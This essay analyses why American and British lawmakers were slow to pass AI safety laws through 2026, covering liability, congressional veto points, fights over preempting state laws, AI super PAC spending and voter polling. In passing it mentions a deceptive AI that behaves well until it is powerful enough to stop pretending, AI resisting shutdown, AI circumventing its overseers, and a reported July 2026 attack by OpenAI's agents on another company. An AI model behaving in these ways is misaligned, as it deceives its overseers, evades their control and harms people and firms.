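Sacks thinks that companies already have good legal reasons to be careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, describes him as wanting product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI. Companies know before they sell a dangerous product that its victims can sue. Some of Trump's opponents partly agree. In an interview with Bloomberg, Sacks endorsed a statement by Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that companies with unsafe models could face civil or even criminal cases (凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), in Chinese). Trump claims more broadly that the government already has tremendous power over these companies.

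When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development in September, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. ANI's *If they can't do it, step aside* quotes him telling the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Johnson likewise said the companies could regulate themselves and do so whenever they wanted.

Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but its shareholders can expect to lose at most $10 billion. A $50 billion safeguard that removed the danger would save the public far more than it cost, but the shareholders would lose money on it. Nobody could sue after an extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally prefer liability to rules that try to predict harm, add that it can be hard to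 prove what caused the damage. Europe has stricter product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026, but it also enforces the AI Act.

A company that slows down alone also faces the problem in the table above, with rival companies in place of China. In July about 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop ways to pace automated AI development, which suggests that many of them didn't expect their employers to manage it alone. Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law (the rules against collusion between competitors) so that companies could discuss slowing down together. Sacks called this a request to form a cartel, but wrote in the same post that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. Rivals that agree to hold back a product risk breaking the antitrust law he refused to relax.

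Sacks also admitted to the companies, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Officials who can't see a danger can't use existing law against it in time, which is a good argument for transparency rules. Sacks told Bloomberg that narrow standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea, as long as the auditors had no ties to AI companies.

### How to recognise reasoned disagreement

A leader's disagreement is more likely to be reasoned if the leader can state the opposing argument, can name evidence that would change the decision, and changes position when that evidence arrives. These signs are more informative than the leader's motives, because a belief that suits a politician may still be true.

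The economist Bryan Caplan calls the first of these checks an "ideological Turing test", which people pass if their opponents would accept their summary as fair. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to passing when they describe the fear that a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has not publicly given such a summary. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he called Coxon's warning a "doom loop" and trusted the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government to reduce any harm. Michael also had a reason to distrust the source, because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. But OpenAI researchers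 had also backed the warning, and the dispute with Anthropic is no reason to distrust them.

A leader who has thought about the question should also be able to say what would change the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and they want governments to be ready to change course if it isn't. Johnson told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had a solution". That condition requires a remedy, so more evidence of danger would not meet it. He also agreed that guardrails were needed to keep AI from running away, so he can't have thought the danger was imaginary.

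Two days later Johnson told reporters that AI needed independent auditors and transparency from developers. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June would require both from the largest companies. Johnson may have objected to other parts of the bill, but a proposal for these two measures already existed. His own reasons don't explain why they were still waiting for a vote, which he has the power to schedule as Speaker.

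Sacks said he would support a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough. That identifies evidence that could justify slowing down, but leaves the company to judge it. He told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic", and he suspected political actors of amplifying it before the midterm elections. If he was right, the alarm should have faded after the vote, but at the end of November the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warned Andy Burnham about the growing risks. They may have had their own motives, but the American midterms were unlikely to be one.

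The third check is the hardest to apply, because leaders rarely say in advance what would change their minds. Rishi Sunak came closest in 2023, when he put off legislation until his government understood the technology better. He lost the next election before it was clear whether he would act on his new institute's findings.

Leaders who want strict rules should face the same checks. A politician who demands a ban on superintelligence because the ban is popular is no better informed than one who dismisses the danger because the industry is important in his state. In 2025, AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, so anyone who relies on that forecast should worry less if this hasn't happened by 2035.

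A journalist could apply the first two checks to Johnson in a few minutes by asking him why researchers think an AI system might resist being switched off and what an independent auditor would have to find before he supported a binding limit. The third check would require asking him again after the next serious incident.

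## Which rules of lawmaking stop a bill that many members support?

In the US Congress, a committee chair, a chamber's leader, 41 senators or the president can usually stop a bill that most members support. Political scientists call an office or vote with this power a veto point. In Britain, the government can stop almost any bill, but hardly anyone can stop a bill that the government and its own MPs support. The American rules explain much of why Congress has passed no strict AI law. They explain less about why milder bills didn't get a vote, and the British rules don't explain Britain's lack of an AI bill at all.

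### From committee to the president

Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, and if it isn't enacted by 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

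A House bill goes first to the committees that cover its subject, and a chair who dislikes it can refuse to hold a vote. Broad AI bills are especially easy to block this way because AI affects commerce, defence, the courts and much else. A single AI committee would help, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint AI committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on 1 December to Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. A chair who opposes a new committee may be just as worried about AI as its supporters, but want to write the law himself.

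A bill that gets through committee still needs time on the floor. The Speaker largely decides what the House votes on, and the majority leader does the same in the Senate. House members can go around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. In November 2025, a petition forced a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Speaker Johnson had resisted a vote for months, but the House passed the bill 427 to 1. Members of the majority party rarely sign such petitions, though, because signing defies their own leaders.

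In the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills, prolonging debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must then approve the same text. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026), and at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). Runoffs for two Louisiana seats on 12 December could lower the last figure in the table to 28.

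| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Overriding a veto is harder in the Senate than in the House. If every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators would have to join them, a quarter of the party's senators, compared with 30 Republicans in the House, about a sixth of its members there. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans required, and several of the new Democratic senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states.

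Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants governments to slow AI development, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. The subject divides the parties less than most, and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action. Wiblin is much less hopeful about overriding a veto. At today's level of concern, he expects Congress could do so only by weakening the rules until they were of little use.

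*Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, explains why a bill that many members support can fail. If senators are ranked from most to least keen on regulating AI, the 60th determines how strict a law can be when the president is willing to sign it, and the 67th does when he isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 senators would accept mandatory incident reports, 62 would accept independent audits and 45 would accept licences. With a willing president and House, Congress could require reports and audits. Against a veto it could require only reports, and licences would fail either way.

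Briefing senators therefore helps only if it persuades those whose votes decide the outcome. The 30th senator in the line was going to vote yes anyway. Zelizer's experiment found that briefings had the most effect on legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, and few of the senators who would decide an override are likely to be among them.

Persuading Trump would help a bill more than persuading any senator, because a bill he was willing to sign would need only four Republican senators, instead of the 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives needed to override his veto. Before the election he said that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). He sounded more flexible on 1 December, when he pointed out that he had the veto but said that he and the Democrats both wanted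 to make deals, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. He mentioned healthcare in those remarks but did not mention AI.

A bill can also lose votes after a veto. In December 2025 Trump vetoed a bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado. The bill had passed both chambers without opposition, but the House failed to override the veto. Republicans who publicly support an AI bill may not vote to override their own president.

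### The fight over state laws

Congress has spent much of its time on AI arguing about preemption, or whether federal rules should override state ones.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then wrote that she opposed the ban and hadn't known it was there. So ignorance can affect votes, although Greene had missed a clause in a long bill rather than an argument about AI.

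Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, through a procedure called reconciliation. Such a bill may contain only measures that affect the budget, so senators turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. States that regulated AI would lose subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had promoted the idea. Supporters argued that differing state laws held American firms back in competing with China.

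The opposition crossed party lines. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. As a compromise, Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, a five-year moratorium that would have spared child safety laws and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. Blackburn backed out and, according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, said that Congress couldn't block state protections until it had passed its own.

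On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin was larger than the real opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. He claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. The ban needed only a simple majority, so the filibuster didn't defeat it. Republicans held 53 seats and had the president's support, but they couldn't agree among themselves.

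That November, Republicans looked for another bill to attach the proposal to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They failed again, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" laws lose access to some broadband money. The order also directs Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI.

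A president can't repeal a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has made this objection at every stage. But the White House can pressure state legislators. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by another Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so defying the White House on AI evidently didn't turn Republican voters against him.

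The White House published its own framework for a federal law on 20 March 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The goals AP lists are protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. None of these concerns catastrophe, so states with frontier safety laws would have had little reason to trade those laws for the national standard.

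The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June went further, backing its safety duties for large developers with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would override state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This preemption led some people who wanted a federal safety law to oppose the main one proposed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to object.

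| Proposal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI regulation, later a condition for federal money |
| House draft, June 2026 | Three-year override of laws on developing AI; laws on using it stand |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stricter state laws stand; weaker ones give way |

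Each version leaves more power to the states, and the last may leave them too much to pass. Companies want a federal law largely because it would replace the state ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, told a panel in December that what matters is whether there is "a harmonized national approach". Under Trahan's revision, a company could still face stricter rules in California than in Texas. Obernolte hasn't signed on to it, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her bill could pass the new House on Democratic votes alone but not the Senate, and Trump has spent a year trying to override state laws.

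Both sides have a case. Fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. The trade group estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Fiefia, who was on the same panel, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress wrote a weak standard and then stopped paying attention, states couldn't correct the mistake in time. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

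Congress could therefore conceivably agree to set strong rules for frontier models and override state laws only there. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, has said that preemption makes sense "only if you've got strong guardrails", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who favours some preemption, admitted in the same article that its supporters don't agree on where to set the level. The problem is disagreement about federal rules, and the 60-vote threshold makes it harder to resolve because neither party can settle it alone.

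### Ways round a veto

Congress can attach an AI measure to a bill that the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill or a bill that funds the government. The measure could then gain votes that it would never win alone. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to finance the American institute that tests frontier models. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. A funding bill gives Congress less leverage, since Trump endured a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. Both kinds of bill still need 60 votes in the Senate, and party leaders strongly influence what goes into them.

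Schumer named reconciliation as one way to act without Republicans (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Reconciliation avoids the filibuster but not the veto, and it suits spending and taxes better than safety rules. Congress could probably use it to pay for more testing, but not to require a company to pass the tests.

Funding bills can also restrain the executive. In 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop states carrying out their medical marijuana laws, and it has renewed the ban many times. A similar clause could keep the department's AI task force from suing states over frontier safety laws. State laws matter more if Trump would veto a federal law, because he can't veto state laws. Wiblin wants California to act as a stopgap for this reason, but broad federal preemption would prevent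 that.

Committees can hold hearings without anyone's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena companies and question their staff under oath. Wiblin would ask which models the companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether any safety tests went so badly that they didn't publish the results. The answers could correct ignorance, since even David Sacks admitted that he can't see what the companies see in their labs. But a committee can't order a company to stop training a model, and companies can fight subpoenas in court.

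The Senate also confirms or rejects many senior officials by a simple majority vote. Senators could reject a nominee who dismissed the danger of AI catastrophe, or demand promises in exchange for their votes. But presidents often avoid confirmation votes by appointing acting officials, and Wiblin considers confirmation the least important of his routes.

Some measures might be popular enough to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks requirements to protect AI models from Chinese theft could win 70 or more senators, and that whistleblower protections might too. None of this would slow AI development, which he thinks is necessary. These routes suit the modest rules that many sceptics accept.

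### Britain's single gatekeeper

A British government with a majority faces none of these obstacles. Its bills take priority for most of the House of Commons' time, and no president can veto them. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it doesn't vote down a promise from the governing party's manifesto, and Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for frontier AI companies. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so it could have passed an AI bill at any point since taking office. When ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April 2025, their bill to take control of a steelworks in Scunthorpe went from introduction to royal assent that day.

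Private members' bills, which backbenchers introduce, very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. One example is ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced by Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who also tabled the shutdown amendment to the cyber bill. The bill would criminalise developing AI able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities responsible for it, and would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

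The Commons usually sets aside 13 Fridays in a session for private members' bills. Bills from 20 MPs chosen by ballot get priority. If no time remains for debate, a single MP can block a bill by calling "object". If there is time, opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends, unless at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate. ControlAI's statement had about 46 supporters in the Commons by May 2026. Even if all of them gave up a Friday in their constituencies to vote with Sobel, he would have less than half the votes he needs to close the debate.

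The government can rescue a backbencher's blocked proposal by introducing its own bill. In June 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope objected to a private member's bill that would have made it a crime to photograph up someone's skirt without consent. Ministers introduced their own version within a week, and it became law the following February. Sobel's bill would be far more contentious, but if Burnham wanted even a mild version of it, neither the Friday queue nor a lone objector could stop him.

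Constraint could still explain slow regulation in Britain, but it would have to come from outside Parliament, for instance from fear of the American government's reaction.

### Do the rules explain delay on AI?

Congress is slow on most subjects. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 15,000 bills, and fewer than 300 became law. Warner complained to Raw Story that the United States has no federal law on privacy or social media. Almost any bill that would impose new duties on large technology companies stalls, including bills on AI.

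But some technology laws have passed quickly under the same rules. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to the American market, eight days after members introduced the bill. Leaders attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, and Biden signed it in April. The Take It Down Act, on intimate images shared without consent, passed almost unanimously. One law was aimed at China and the other at an abuse that nobody defends. The filibuster and the veto hardly matter when nearly everyone agrees, so they can't be the whole reason that AI safety bills fail.

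The TikTok law also shows that a president may not enforce a statute after Congress passes it. Trump took office the day after the law's deadline and repeatedly postponed enforcement. A president who lost a fight over an AI safety law could do the same.

Leaders have used their powers when they wanted something on AI. House Republicans put the ban on state laws into the most important bill of 2025. According to Lau and colleagues, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip export controls to the annual defence bill in November 2026, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Yet none of the 11 House AI bills had reached the floor by mid-September, and Schumer didn't put a frontier safety bill to a vote while he led the Senate majority in 2023 and 2024.

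A leader who won't schedule a vote constrains ordinary members, but the leader is making a choice. Johnson can't cite his own control of the agenda as his reason for not acting. He could say that a vote would have been pointless because the Senate or Trump would have stopped the bill, and he might have been right. Leaders often avoid votes they expect to lose or that would divide their party, so one can't infer from the lack of a vote how many members supported the bill.

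Jeffries is due to become Speaker in January, and Democrats will run every House committee. If Republican control of the agenda was the main obstacle, a bill on audits and incident reports should reach the House floor within months. If the bill is still in committee a year later, disputes among Democrats over preemption and jurisdiction will be a more likely explanation than the filibuster or Trump's veto, neither of which can stop the House from voting.

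## How much do industry money and voters matter?

Industry money has probably made American AI laws weaker, but it explains only part of the delay. The big campaign committees were formed in August 2025, more than two years after the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Britain, which had no such committees, also put off its AI law. Voters' priorities may explain more. Large majorities want stricter rules for AI, but before the autumn of 2026 few politicians had reason to think they would lose their seats for ignoring them.

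### What the money bought in 2026

AI companies' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025, according to federal disclosures. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3 million over the same period. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on privacy and child safety. The disclosures don't show how much of this money was spent on AI issues, or whether a company was lobbying for or against a rule.

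The sums spent on elections are much larger. Most of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the best-known network of AI super PACs, launched with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors.

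A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

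| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million for |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

So the side that wanted stricter rules spent more. Stan cites a lower figure for AI super PAC spending, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, probably because the networks' own figures include state races and general advertising. Either total is small compared with the $445 million Elon Musk spent on the election.

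Leading the Future's 41 winners are weak evidence of its influence, because a committee that backs safe incumbents can win nearly every race without changing a result. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Committees linked to Leading the Future did risk $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. But Stan also cites a tally of the closest races in which most Republicans backed by either network lost, so their party evidently mattered more than their position on AI.

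The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future set out to defeat him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The $8 million therefore may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on AI, but it did show other politicians that they could face similar spending if they sponsor an AI law.

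The attack on Bores also hurt the network behind it. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

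### Changing votes, deterring members and shaping beliefs

Money could slow a law by changing how members of Congress vote, by deterring them from raising AI, or by shaping what they believe about it. Changing votes is the most familiar route and has the weakest evidence. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against what the donors wanted. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes any effect hard to isolate.

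But when Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed 101 senior congressional aides in 2016, 45% said they had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave money to their member. Aides don't vote on bills, but in most offices they advise the member before a vote.

Some candidates backed by Leading the Future have not followed its positions. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, said that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. However, a minority of senators can block a bill, so opponents of a strict law may be able to weaken it with access to only a few of them.

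The threat of industry spending could deter regulation without changing any votes, because a member who fears an expensive campaign against them may never introduce a bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

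The crypto industry had already shown how this might be done. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. The following year, many Democrats voted for a cryptocurrency law the industry wanted. It looks as though the spending deterred them from opposing it, although they had other reasons to support the law, including a president willing to sign it.

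A threat of this kind weakens as more people defy it. With $100 million, Leading the Future could have paid for about 12 campaigns the size of the one against Bores. That is enough to target all of the members of Congress who speak up about AI if there are ten of them, but if there are 120, each has about a one in ten chance of being targeted. Deterrence should therefore have been strongest in late 2025, when few members had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

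Deterrence is hard to test because nobody can count the bills that members were too afraid to write. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, which is weak evidence that his defeat didn't scare members off. But their bill would also restrict state laws, which Leading the Future wants, so they may have had little to fear from the group.

Money may do more by shaping what members believe, because it gets lobbyists and donors a chance to make their case. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some offices this, chosen at random. Senior people in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. The experiment didn't measure whether the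 meetings changed anyone's mind.

In 2024 lobbyists for a loose alliance that included IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz told lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict rules would give America's lead to China. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Obernolte said that his colleagues had become "much more realistic" about AI. He said its harms did not include "an army of evil robots". If his colleagues dismissed the danger because they didn't expect a robot army, they rejected a different argument from the one researchers make, and lobbying may have contributed to their ignorance.

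### The case of Ted Lieu

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote in the New York Times in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out", and called for a federal agency to regulate it. That May he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By the spring of 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and he told Politico he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. "Okay, maybe we should be scared," he said, but first he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". In 2026 he sponsored an AI shutdown bill.

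Critics of the industry can point out that Lieu became more sceptical just as the companies' campaign got going. But he represents a safe Democratic district near Los Angeles, so a threat to spend money against him would have frightened him less than it would most members. If the industry influenced him, it more likely did so through arguments.

His own words suggest a different explanation, that he may have asked for evidence and then received some. In 2024 he said that fear alone was not enough to write a law on, but he didn't call the danger imaginary. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which drew on a search of public statements around the end of 2025, still placed him among the members most concerned about safety. Then in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked another company, a much more definite harm than any he could have named in 2024.

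Constraint could also explain the change. Lieu co-led the task force with Obernolte, who opposed licences for frontier AI, and Republicans controlled the House. Lieu could get more from a joint report by asking for modest rules than by demanding strict ones. By 2026 the public was more worried, and a stricter bill was less risky for him.

Lieu's demand for a specific harm fits disagreement best, but we would also expect it if lobbyists had persuaded him to raise his standard of proof. A list of the lobbyists he met in 2023 and 2024, and what they gave him to read, would help settle the question, but members of Congress don't have to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

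### Companies that ask for rules

The industry has no single position on regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies wanted development to slow so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP adds that nobody knows how much oversight these companies would accept in practice.

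A company that expects to be regulated has good reason to ask early for the rules it prefers, such as a mild federal law instead of state laws. At OpenAI, Altman has called for slower development, while Brockman has helped pay for a network that opposes strict rules. Brockman gave his own money, and two executives can disagree, but a senator who hears from both could reasonably doubt what OpenAI wants.

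DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was a stronger signal than AI companies' requests for rules are, because DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, invests in many AI companies, and a rule that Anthropic could easily afford to follow might ruin some of them.

### What voters want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The share who said "too fast" was 54% among Republicans and 76% among Democrats. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

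Few people would call human control unimportant, so that last question doesn't show what they would give up for it. Quinnipiac University asked about a trade-off the same week, and 86% of 1,202 adults supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of voters in the most competitive House districts preferred guardrails to no regulation. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and voters who wanted only light rules would also have had to choose guardrails.

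British opinion is similar. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of 2,344 adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. The government was promising a bill at the time, so the ministers who later dropped it can't have been following these voters.

### How much voters care

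Support for a rule is different from salience, which is how much an issue affects whom people vote for. Someone can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote entirely on the price of food. Pollsters measured salience in several ways before and during the November election, and the results varied enormously depending on the question asked.

| Poll | Question | AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
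| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | 35% | 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Is this issue extremely important to your vote? | 30% (data-centre construction) | 50% |
| Exit polling | How much did AI and data centres affect your decision? | 56% "crucial" or "a major factor" | – |
| CNN's early exit poll | Which one issue was your top concern? | Not listed | 39% |

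Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* puts data centres only one point above climate change, which came last of 11 issues with 29%. The CNN figures in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) add up to 100% across six subjects other than AI, so voters apparently couldn't pick AI.

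The 56% that campaigners like to cite is the least informative figure, because a voter can call something a major factor when asked about it directly and would still have voted the same way without it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre built in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so AI was not important enough to make most of them switch sides.

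Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most significant cause of the backlash against Trump's party. That seems plausible but is hard to check, because more than 60% of voters disapproved of the president and Democrats gained both where AI was a big issue and where it wasn't. A study would have to compare similar districts where only some candidates campaigned on AI, and even then, those candidates would probably be the ones whose voters already cared about it.

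### Data centres are not superintelligence

Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres in November. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45. The two counts probably include different measures, but on either count voters backed limits in most cases.

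Opponents of data centres mainly objected to higher electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year before. People can have all these concerns without having an opinion about whether humans could lose control of AI. If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may just build it in another town.

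CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good, as most voters do, were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. Some of the anger at data centres may therefore be anger at AI itself. But we can't tell from these votes how many people fear extinction and how many fear for their jobs or dislike the companies.

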